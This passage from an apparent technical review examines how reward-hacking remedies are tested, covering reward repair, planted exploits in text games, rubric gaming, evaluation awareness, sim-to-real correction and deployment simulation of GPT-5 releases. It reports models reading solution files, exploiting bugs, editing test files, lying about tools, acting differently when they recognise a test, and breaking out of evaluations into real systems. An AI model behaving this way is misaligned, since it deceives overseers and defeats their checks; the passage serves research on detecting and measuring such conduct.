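A developer can also try to correct the reward function instead of keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour. In the cleaning grid, Osei added a penalty for covering dirt and for still holding a piece of dirt at the end of an episode. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and kept. The increase in the proxy over an episode therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so the penalty measures the objective gap exactly. The agent trained with it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. It also trained for longer than the first agent and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not be the only reason for this result. Osei could write an exact penalty only because the grid is so simple that every way dirt can leave the sensor's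 view without being delivered can be listed.

A more general approach learns the correction from people's judgements. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a proxy and add a correction that is zero at first. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, pair its runs with runs of a reference policy, collect a preference for one run in each pair, and refit the correction.

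Many corrections can fit the same two preferences, so the fitting rule favours small changes. If the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the rule discourages any change to the rewards in either run. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, the rule favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's. In the help service, training on clicks would produce always-C, and the method would then compare sessions with C to sessions with A or B. The proxy ranks C higher, but a judge who knows whether each problem was solved would mostly prefer the others. The correction would lower the reward for C and leave the 0.60 for B largely unchanged.

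The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments with three training runs each. No people took part. A program produced the preferences from the true reward, choosing the first run of a pair with probability

1/(1 + e^−d)

where d is the first run's total true reward minus the second's. The known objective thus has two jobs here, standing in for the human judge and scoring the final policy.

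Within the allowed number of preferences, the repaired proxies matched or beat every alternative in all four environments. The alternatives included learning a reward function from preferences alone and keeping the original proxy with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. In every environment except traffic, the improvement over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round. The trained policies also outperformed the reference policy. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so a reference policy apparently doesn't need to be good to provide a useful contrast.

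Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then optimised the repaired reward functions for longer than they had during the repair. Performance was maintained or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but eventually declined in the glucose simulator. The repaired reward functions are still proxies, so with enough additional training a policy can find errors that the repair did not correct.

### Planted exploits for language models

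For most tasks people give a language model, nobody can write the full intended objective as a formula, but it is easier to specify that certain actions are cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave the model playing each of 21 text games access to a simulated file system that contained opportunities to cheat. Depending on the game, the model could read a file with the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions, or write text into what its opponent sees. A program recorded each use of these opportunities, so no person or other model had to interpret the transcript to measure the cheating.

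The experiment covered 12 models, with five runs per game. Each run consisted of three games in a row, and the model kept its memory of the earlier ones.

| Planted opportunity | Average share of runs in which models used it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Read the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Exploit a bug | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Alter what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

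The overall average was 17.2%. A model's score on one opportunity was a poor predictor of its score on the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, exploited bugs less often than any other model but altered what its opponent saw more often than any other, so a test with a single kind of exploit could have ranked it first or last. Small differences are weak evidence, however, because only five games contained a bug, which gives 25 runs per model and a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

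Because the makers control the environment, they can also vary one condition at a time. When Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models cheated more often. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, and two of the five models in that experiment cheated less.

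In sequences of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive. A simpler explanation is that the model had found the solution file and still had its location in memory, and their measurement cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The automatic record detects its defined events exactly, but those events only approximate cheating. A model that opens the solution file while exploring counts as cheating even if it never uses the answer. The record also misses a model that wins by a trick nobody planted. A computed true reward can reveal such a trick, as the game score did with the stationary plane in Riverraid.

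### A stronger judge in place of the objective

When researchers can't define the objective with a formula or a list of forbidden actions, they often use a more accurate evaluator in its place. They train a language model on the scores of a less accurate evaluator and track its progress with the more accurate one, usually called the gold reward model or gold judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that, for learned reward models, the gold score rises and then falls as training on the less accurate score continues. The help service with n candidates follows the same curve.

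In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the large model for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation. Unlike a gold model, the game score in Riverraid and the commute time in the traffic simulator can't be hacked in this sense, because they are the objective by definition.

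In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A judge model marks which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested it on a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same replies. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so they could not use it for training.

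Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a second experiment on scientific questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Late in training, the replies were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" without adding much content.

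Yang and colleagues stress that their gold judge is not ground truth, so they rely on the direction of the gap between the two curves rather than its size. If the gold judge were too strict by a constant amount, its whole curve would be lower, but that could not make it fall while the other curve rises. A judge whose errors change as the replies change could produce this divergence. The curves alone cannot rule that out, but the empty templates in the replies make it less likely.

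Both judges also grade against the same rubric on the test prompts. If the rubric omits something that matters to patients, neither score will reflect its loss. Comparing the scores can detect a policy that gets credit from the training judge for criteria it doesn't meet, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the criteria are right.

Yang and colleagues used the gold score to test a remedy. They left out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that no single trick would earn a reward every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the scientific ones. Giving more weight to the most discriminating criteria instead lowered the medical score to 27.0%. Most comparisons rest on one training run per condition, so the smaller differences could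 be due to chance.

The remedy slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak. On the scientific questions, the ordinary method peaked at 67.5%, about ten points above the remedy's later average. On this measure, stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than changing the rubric. But finding the peak requires the gold judge, and because it is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, it probably overstates how good the best version was.

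## From a known environment to a deployed system

In five environments with a known objective, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a flawed proxy with an occupancy penalty and ended with better results than the base policy. A developer might infer that the same penalty will prevent reward hacking in a product. That inference needs six further premises:

1. The objective that the researchers stipulated is the one people hold.
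2. The flaws that they built in resemble flaws that arise by accident.
3. Any judge that stands in for the objective is sound.
4. The policy acts the same way whether or not it recognises a test.
5. People and institutions do not adapt to the policy.
6. The test is closed, so nothing the policy does in it reaches real systems.

If a premise is false, the remedy may still work, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it will.

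### Whose objective the environment contains

The glucose simulator is the clearest case against the first premise, since Pan and colleagues take the cost of treatment as the true reward and Laidlaw and colleagues take health. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also take health as the objective, although they describe their environments as those from Pan and colleagues' study. Pan and colleagues are not quite consistent themselves, since they list the objective as minimising health risk in their summary table but argue in the text from the position of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment.

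The choice of objective can reverse the verdict on a policy. At the prices Pan and colleagues use, one hospital visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Suppose a new policy gives a patient 10 more units a day and prevents one visit every two years. Over those two years, the extra insulin costs $2,336 and the avoided visit saves $1,350, so the policy is worse on cost but better on health. A remedy that kept training away from this policy would prevent a reward hack in the study where the objective is cost, but would block an improvement in the study where it is health.

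Some of the theory still applies after this reversal. Correlation is symmetric, so if cost is a correlated proxy for health under the base policy, health is an equally correlated proxy for cost. The bound on the true gain holds for every objective with a given correlation, whichever of the two people care about. The measured results are limited to health: the penalised policies scored better on it, but the patient's bills could have gone up or down. The reversal is also inexact, because the cost in the earlier study includes hospital visits as well as insulin.

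Researchers can partly avoid the problem by scoring each policy under several objectives, which takes little extra work in a simulator. If a remedy improves both health and cost, the operator does not need to decide which matters more, but if it improves only one, somebody has to make that choice, and more simulation will not help them make it.

### Planted flaws and accidental ones

Researchers usually test remedies on proxies with flaws that a policy will learn to exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their training settings mainly so that the policy would optimise the proxy properly and hack it when no penalty was applied. A remedy cannot be tested on hacking that never happens, but this choice means that ordinary training ends badly in every test case. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks lowered the true reward for only five of their nine proxies. For the other four, a penalty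 would have had less to prevent and might still have held back useful learning. An operator who does not know which kind of proxy they have should expect a smaller average benefit from a penalty than in the experiments.

Designers who plant flaws also have a complete list of them. The method of Roth and colleagues automatically records only the opportunities to cheat that the designers added, so it assumes that the original game has no bugs. The designers also decide how hard each opportunity is to find. In the default setting for one-player games, the solution file is one folder down, while in the hardest setting it is encrypted and the key is in another folder. Models cheated less when cheating was harder, so any measured rate of cheating depends partly on how hard the designers made it.

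There is nevertheless good evidence that planted and accidental flaws are often of the same kind. Roth and colleagues cite a report from METR, which evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking in 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. They also cite Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet returning the values a test expected, or editing the test files, instead of writing a general solution. Nobody planted those opportunities, and they closely resemble a readable solution file or a bug in a game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most catalogued cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that rewards some behaviour too much. If they are right, a remedy for excessive reward would cover many accidents that nobody has anticipated.

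A model may exploit similar kinds of flaw at different rates. Across the models that Roth and colleagues tested, the correlation between reading planted solutions and exploiting planted bugs is about 0.01, although the samples are small. Stopping a model from reading solution files might not change how often it exploits bugs.

### Judges that training could exploit

In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward and one with 70 million as the proxy. A policy could hack the larger model too, so its scores are reliable, at best, for replies that nobody has optimised to score well on it.

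That may be enough for the experiment, because the policy trained only on the small model's scores. The researchers used the large model's scores to choose the penalty's strength, but choosing among a few settings optimizes against those scores far less than training on them would.

They also used GPT-4o mini as a second judge to compare replies from the trained policies with replies from the base policy. With a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, the trained policies won a median of 52.8% of comparisons, and all five runs fell between 52.0% and 54.0%. The usual penalty in this kind of training is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows more slowly when a policy moves far from the base policy. With that penalty, the median was 51.5%, but one run won only 11.9%. Like the first judge's results, these indicate that the chi-squared penalty prevented a collapse, but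 they also suggest that the improvement over the base policy was slight. If both judges favored a quality that people do not care about, such as a confident tone, neither judge's results would reveal the error.

A related difficulty is that simulated human judges may not make the consistent mistakes that people make. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated preferences from the true reward with random mistakes. If two sessions differ only in that one solved the problem, their formula gives a 73% chance of preferring the better one. Over 100 such comparisons, random mistakes would very rarely produce a majority for the worse sessions. But a person who believes reply C's promise that the fault will clear makes the same mistake every time, so more comparisons would make the wrong correction more certain.

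The task would also be much harder for people than for the program. A run in the glucose simulator has 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days. The program adds up the true reward over each run, while a doctor would have to compare two 20-day records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting that many expert judgements would be prohibitively expensive, which is a fair reason to simulate them. They also tested noisier preferences, but noise is a different problem from a consistent bias.

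### Policies that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters if the model then behaves differently. A small network that controls cars in a traffic simulator has no concept of a test, but a language model's training data includes a great deal about how people test language models.

Let a be the share of test sessions that the model treats as tests, and b the share of real sessions that it treats as tests. Let h_T be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and h_R its rate otherwise. Then

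rate in the test = a·h_T + (1 − a)·h_R

rate in use = b·h_T + (1 − b)·h_R

and the test understates the rate in use by (a − b)(h_R − h_T).

A remedy can appear to work when it has only made the model better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the sessions it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and that it mistakes 10% of real sessions for tests. If it recognises half of the test sessions as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1% and the rate in use is 1.8%. If training then raises the share of test sessions it recognises to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls by 80%, to 0.2%, while the rate in use stays at 1.8%.

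Two studies indicate that models can often distinguish tests from real use, and that awareness of being tested can change their behavior. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to classify a mixture of tests and real interactions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a simple human baseline. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied training meant to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. It cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But awareness of being in a test also made covert actions less common, and the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

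The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. The 2026 results of Roth and colleagues are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 never read a planted solution, while the older o3 did so in 29.1% of runs. But a model that avoids the file because it recognises a trap leaves the same record as one that would never cheat. The same ambiguity applies to the Claude and Gemini models, which cheated less when told that they would be replaced if they lost. The theatrical threat may have made the game look more like a test, although the experiment did not examine that explanation.

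In the formula, the error disappears if the model cannot tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same in both. Evaluators can therefore make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do. They can also change what the model believes about its situation and measure how its behaviour changes. A test can also overstate the problem, because a model that thinks it is only playing a game may cheat more freely than it would with real users.

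### People and developers who adapt

The simulated drivers in the traffic environment follow a fixed rule, travelling as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. If a car stops on the ramp, they wait behind it. Real drivers would go around it or report it, and the operator would probably switch the system off within hours. Adaptation by drivers and operators can make a failure less harmful than it was in the simulator.

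Differences between the simulator and the real world can also undermine a remedy. In the pandemic simulator, each level of restrictions directly changes how people behave. Pan and colleagues note that early restrictions, imposed before people see signs of infection, could cause public unrest, and they include a political cost in the true reward. A real population might also stop complying, so the same restrictions would prevent fewer infections. A penalty for political cost accounts for people disliking the restrictions, but not for the restrictions becoming less effective.

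Developers adapt too, and this can defeat a penalty that works perfectly in a single test. Suppose the help service limits each new release to a small departure from the current policy, and every release doubles the share of sessions that receive reply C. The first policy sends C in 0.1% of sessions. The share is 12.8% after seven releases and 51.2% after nine, and the next release can send C every time. If the proportions of A and B otherwise stay the same, the chi-squared divergence from one release to the next never exceeds 1, but from the first policy to the last it is 999. Training one policy against one fixed base policy in a known environment would never show this cumulative change.

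Researchers could find this problem by simulating ten releases in a row, with each policy serving as the base for the next. Simulating how people adapt is harder because researchers have to specify how quickly users lose trust or learn to work around a system, and often nobody knows. They can still try several plausible assumptions and check whether the remedy works under all of them.

### Tests that are not closed

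In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into the systems of real organisations. The simulators of traffic and blood sugar are not connected to outside systems, so the premise holds for them. For agents with network access, developers have to check the test's isolation as carefully as its scores. If the isolation fails, the test can cause harm, and the developers no longer know the full environment in which the agent acted.

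### Do failures transfer better than successes?

With so many premises in doubt, one might trust only the negative results. Researchers working in a known environment have advantages that no operator has, including knowledge of the true reward. If a remedy fails even there, the failure is a counterexample to any general guarantee that it works. A success shows only that the remedy can work.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no action penalty from a broad class can guarantee that a policy with a higher penalised proxy score has a higher true reward. For any such penalty and any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a four-state environment in which some policy raises the penalised proxy score and lowers the true reward.

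The construction is easiest to follow for a correlation of 0.5. The base policy spends three quarters of its discounted time in two states where the proxy and the true reward agree and the policy's actions make no difference. It splits the other quarter equally between two states of a machine, working and broken. A working machine earns a true reward of +1 and a proxy reward of −1, while a broken one earns the opposite. The new policy doubles the chance of breaking the machine at each step. The table shows the effect for two discount factors, with values as discounted averages per step.

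| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break per step, base policy | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a break per step, new policy | 2% | 0.2% |
| Change in proxy value | +0.083 | +0.083 |
| Change in true value | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| Difference in actions (KL divergence) | 0.00033 | 0.00003 |
| Difference in occupancy (chi-squared) | 0.028 | 0.028 |

With the longer time horizon, the damage is the same but the difference in actions is ten times smaller. A long enough horizon makes an action penalty of any strength too weak to outweigh the gain on the proxy. The difference in occupancy, however, hardly changes. With the strength the theory recommends, the occupancy penalty is √(1 − 0.5²) × √0.028, or about 0.14. This is more than the proxy gain of 0.083, so the penalised score falls and training would reject the change.

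The proof doesn't depend on any machine of this kind existing, so it doesn't show how often action penalties fail in practice. In the experiments, they clearly improved on the base policy in the traffic simulator, the tomato world and the language model. Anyone who designs the whole environment can make a method fail or succeed, and Laidlaw and colleagues do both with their own method. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct one environment in which a better policy exists but the bound can never show an improvement, and another in which maximising the bound finds the best possible policy.

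But an operator usually needs to know only whether a remedy will work in their own product, not whether it is guaranteed to work in every possible environment. For that question, a pass and a failure in the known environment are both evidence, and the strength of each depends on how often the test is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate remedies would work in the product. Of those that would, 95% also pass in the known environment, and of those that would not, 60% pass anyway because the test is easier. A failure is then much more informative than a pass, because it lowers the chance that a remedy works from 50% to 11%, while a pass raises it only to 61%.

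The asymmetry holds only if good remedies rarely fail the test. If the artificial world is strange enough to defeat 30% of them, a remedy that passes has a 54% chance of being good and one that fails has a 43% chance, so the operator learns little from either result. The reply that a failure may be an artefact of a toy world therefore matters, and there are some grounds for it. Researchers tune training to produce hacking, which may put more pressure on a remedy than a product would. A failure may also come from the implementation instead of the idea, as with the undertrained network that Liu and colleagues found in the earlier method.

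If a failure is an artefact of particular experimental details, it should disappear when researchers change them. A failure that persists with longer training, another random seed and a different simulator is less likely to be an artefact. More tests of this kind would help explain why the repaired reward of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues eventually failed under longer training in the glucose simulator but not in the traffic or pandemic simulators. One failure in three simulators refutes the claim that a repaired reward is always safe to optimise further, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the problem occurs.

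### Existence, mechanisms and rankings

Existence claims carry over most readily from a simulator to a deployed system because a single case is enough to prove them. The experiments show that training on a proxy can produce a worse policy than the initial one, even when the proxy correlates with the true reward. This remains true however much the product differs from the simulator. An operator therefore needs some reason beyond a positive correlation to think that training is safe.

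A mechanism found in simulation can also occur in a deployed system if the same conditions hold there, which an operator can often check. In the highway merge, the policy raises an average over all cars at the expense of the few on the ramp. Similarly, a system in a call centre that measures average call length could improve that average by hanging up on the callers with the hardest problems. The operator can look for this whether or not the traffic simulation is realistic. The stationary plane in Riverraid depends on one bug, but any system rewarded for time without failure may learn to do nothing.

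Rankings of methods are less dependable. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best occupancy penalty beat the best action penalty in all four environments where the two differ, and the counterexample explains why. Together, these are a good reason to try occupancy penalties first. Finer rankings were less stable, as a chi-squared penalty on pairs of situation and action came first in three of the four environments but third in the pandemic simulator. Rankings can also depend on whether a good base policy is available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that repairing the reward matched or beat these penalties, but they focused on settings without a good base policy, where staying close to familiar behaviour is less useful.

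A ranking can also reverse when the measure changes. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) used a simulator to test programs that edit a table of hotel prices. The programs received summaries of how their prices differed from a benchmark policy's, but no revenue figures. The results table shows two measures over 5,000 new episodes. The distance compares the overall mix of prices with the benchmark's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap).

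| Policy | Distance from the benchmark's prices | Revenue per available room |
|---|---|---|
| Starting table | 1.153 | $102.75 |
| Guided search | 0.074 | $99.70 |
| Tree search | 0.214 | $98.91 |
| Language model | 0.266 | $108.47 |
| Direct conversion of the summaries | 0.485 | $107.90 |
| Benchmark | 0 | $108.75 |

Of the four edited policies, the two with prices closest to the benchmark's earned the least, and less than the table they started from. An evaluator would prefer guided search if the objective were resemblance to the benchmark, but the language model if it were revenue. Zhu and Chang limit their conclusions to this one simulator and benchmark, but any claim that one method is better than another should state the measure used.

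Exact settings transfer least well between environments. In the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues' best occupancy penalty gave a median true reward of −1.15 thousand. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the median was −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as training with no penalty. An operator who copied the strength from another environment would see only the proxy reward, which would probably be higher with the weaker penalty.

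## Combining real records with simulation

A developer who doubts a simulator can measure its error with a few real trials, or replace part of it with records of real use. Robotics researchers have developed methods for correcting simulators with real trials, and OpenAI has used logged conversations to forecast how often an unreleased language model will misbehave. Each approach avoids an assumption that the simpler methods need but requires others.

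### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated runs. The developer picks 50 of the simulated set-ups at random, each with its own object and starting position, and recreates them with a real robot. In these 50 set-ups the policy's average score is 0.75 in the simulator, with several simulated runs for each set-up, and 0.60 on the real robot. The simulator was too optimistic by 0.15, so the developer corrects the large simulated average by that amount:

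0.80 + (0.60 − 0.75) = 0.65

The result is higher than the 0.60 from the real trials alone because the 50 set-ups were slightly harder than average. The developer can tell this from the simulator, where the policy scored 0.75 on those set-ups and 0.80 overall.

Badithela and colleagues call their version of this method SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few accurate measurements with many cheap predictions. Astronomers, for example, can have people classify a small sample of galaxy images and a computer vision model classify the rest. If f is the simulated score in a set-up and Y the real score in the same set-up, the estimate is

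average of f over all simulated set-ups + average of (Y − f) over the paired set-ups

The estimate adds one average of f and subtracts another. These cancel in expectation and leave the average of Y, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. The correction turns the environment gap into estimation error, which more real trials can reduce.

An accurate simulator is no longer necessary, but the set-ups tested both in simulation and on the real robot must be a random sample of all the simulated ones, and both groups must represent what the robot will meet in use. Someone must also be able to run the new policy on the real robot without serious risk. The gap between the measured score and the system's actual objective stays the same, because the real trials use a measurable score too.

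This estimate has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with the simulator in place of the fitted reward model. SureSim multiplies each real-minus-simulated difference by a weight, the inverse of the probability that the researchers chose that set-up for a real trial. With 50 set-ups chosen from 2,000, the weight is 40 for every pair. The researchers know the weights exactly because they make the random choice. The robot follows the target policy in every trial, so the trials don't exclude any action that policy would take. The help-service operator who telephoned 200 users to correct a click rate made the same calculation.

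The correction helps only if the simulator predicts which set-ups will go badly. Suppose the difference between real and simulated scores has a standard deviation of 0.40. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 0.057, compared with 0.069 for the 50 real trials alone, making it about as precise as 73 real trials. Unlimited simulation would raise that only to 75, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the 50 differences. If the simulated scores were single runs unrelated to the real results, the standard error would be 0.092, and the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. When real and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for the correction to help.

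In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) make the related criticism that neither bias correction nor importance sampling turns abundant simulation into a proportional gain in knowledge about the real robot. They propose weighting the real trials unequally, based on how confidently a set of varied simulators predicts each result. Unequal weights can introduce bias, so the method beats a plain average only when it reduces variance by more than the square of that bias.

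### What the correction saved on real robots

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a single image. They asked how well one policy, trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, would handle the other objects. Each object's real score was an average over five starting positions, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Its simulated score was an average over 100 runs from nearby positions.

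The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The researchers repeatedly drew 60 of the objects as real-simulated pairs and added up to 700 simulated objects. This narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score from a width of 0.187 to 0.160. Since the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, real testing alone would have needed about 82 objects to match this, which agrees with the reported reduction of just over 25% in real testing. The remaining physical testing was still substantial, at 300 runs for 60 objects in five positions each.

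The other policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had fine-tuned on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the correction no longer helped. The simulation results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but did not predict which objects would cause trouble at the easy positions. A developer can learn the correlation only from the paired trials, so the saving is hard to predict before running them.

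SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials, provided the sampling is random. The study did not fully meet that condition because its extra simulated objects came from a public library of more than 2,100 models. No large collection of real objects with matching models exists. The researchers removed library objects that had no counterpart among the real ones, but the rest may still have been easier or harder to grasp than the real objects. If this difference raised the simulated average by 0.05, the corrected estimate would be almost 0.05 too high, and the error could not be detected from the paired trials.

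Xu and colleagues applied the same correction to a task in which a robot grasps an E-shaped block. They used 1,000 simulated runs and 20 pairs, and repeated the paired trials three times for each policy. They also ran each policy 300 times on the real robot as a reference.

| Policy | Three estimates from 20 real trials | Same three after correction | 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
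| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

After correction, the standard deviation across the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. Three estimates are too few to measure a spread reliably. For π0.5, the real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of 60 pairs, so a corrected estimate from 20 pairs should have a standard error of about 12 points, slightly more than the 11 points for one from real trials alone. For π0, the two standard errors are about equal. The close agreement after correction is therefore unlikely to be typical of this simulator.

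A correction is also specific to the policy that ran in the paired trials. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) examines a simulator built from historical data on a range of products, some managed under a new policy and some under an older one. The simulator's forecasts for the new policy matched outcomes better for products managed under that policy than for the others. Some of the mismatch for the others is not simulator error, since their outcomes came from a different policy. Still, a developer who measured a simulator's error with last year's policy could not assume that the same correction fits this year's.

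### Regenerating replies to logged conversations

A language model's users are much harder to simulate than a robot's table, but a company with a deployed model has records of what they write. Williams and colleagues use these records in a method they call deployment simulation. They pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. They then have the unreleased model write the next reply and count how often the new replies contain misbehavior.

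Importance weights would be useless here, because two language models rarely give the same long reply similar probabilities. The weights multiply over the reply's words or word fragments, as they do over the steps of a session. If the mean squared weight were 1.1 per fragment, it would be about 2.6 trillion for a reply of 300 fragments.

Deployment simulation needs no weights because the new model chooses the action itself. The value of a one-step policy is

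J(π, R) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_a π(a|x) R(x, a)

The logged conversations supply x with the right frequencies, the new model supplies a, and a grader, another language model with written instructions, supplies R. This is the direct method of off-policy evaluation, with the grader replacing the fitted reward model. The log need not contain the new model's replies or any similar ones. An operator of the help service could evaluate always-C this way without ever having sent C, as long as the grader could recognise that the promise in C was false.

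The method relies on four other assumptions:

- The new model's users will start and continue conversations much as the old model's users did.
- The search engine, files and other tools available in the test behave as they do in the product.
- The graders label replies correctly.
- One reply is enough to judge by.

Even a conversation on a familiar topic can violate the first assumption, because the old model wrote the earlier replies in the log, whereas the new model will write them after release. If the new model's manner led people to confide in it over many messages, the old log would contain few such conversations. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

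### Forecasts and live traffic

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output, but also included remarks by the model that it was being tested.

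The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies. The forecasts used conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
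| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that the rates of harassment and fabricated facts would fall, but both rose.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already uses these prompts when deciding on releases, though they cover only nine types of disallowed content. Over three releases, the rate of a given type changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt and the researchers counted the resulting ties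 as wrong. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation predicted 20 correctly and the challenging prompts 16.

The other comparison was with a forecast that every rate would stay the same, and the simulation showed no overall gain over it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test for improvement). It lost the most on fabricated facts, followed by calculator hacking. Its accurate forecast for lying about tools offset more than half of those two losses combined. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score.

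The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These changes matter most for a release, but selecting them after the fact favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all of them. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the nine categories with smaller changes, and a developer does not know before release which group a category will fall into.

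Other summary figures need the same comparison. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, and Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation has a median error of a factor of about 1.5 and a correlation of 0.88, calculated from the published rates. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 1.5 and 0.87. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate highly with the outcome.

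The researchers publicly registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them on April 20 after improving the simulation. By then the model was in use, but they had not yet looked at the results. Once they had, they corrected two mistakes that had made the simulation seem better than it was. After the corrections, the simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts has a p-value of 0.047, and they write that nobody should treat it as confirmatory. The forecasts for the two earlier releases were retrospective.

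### Calculator hacking

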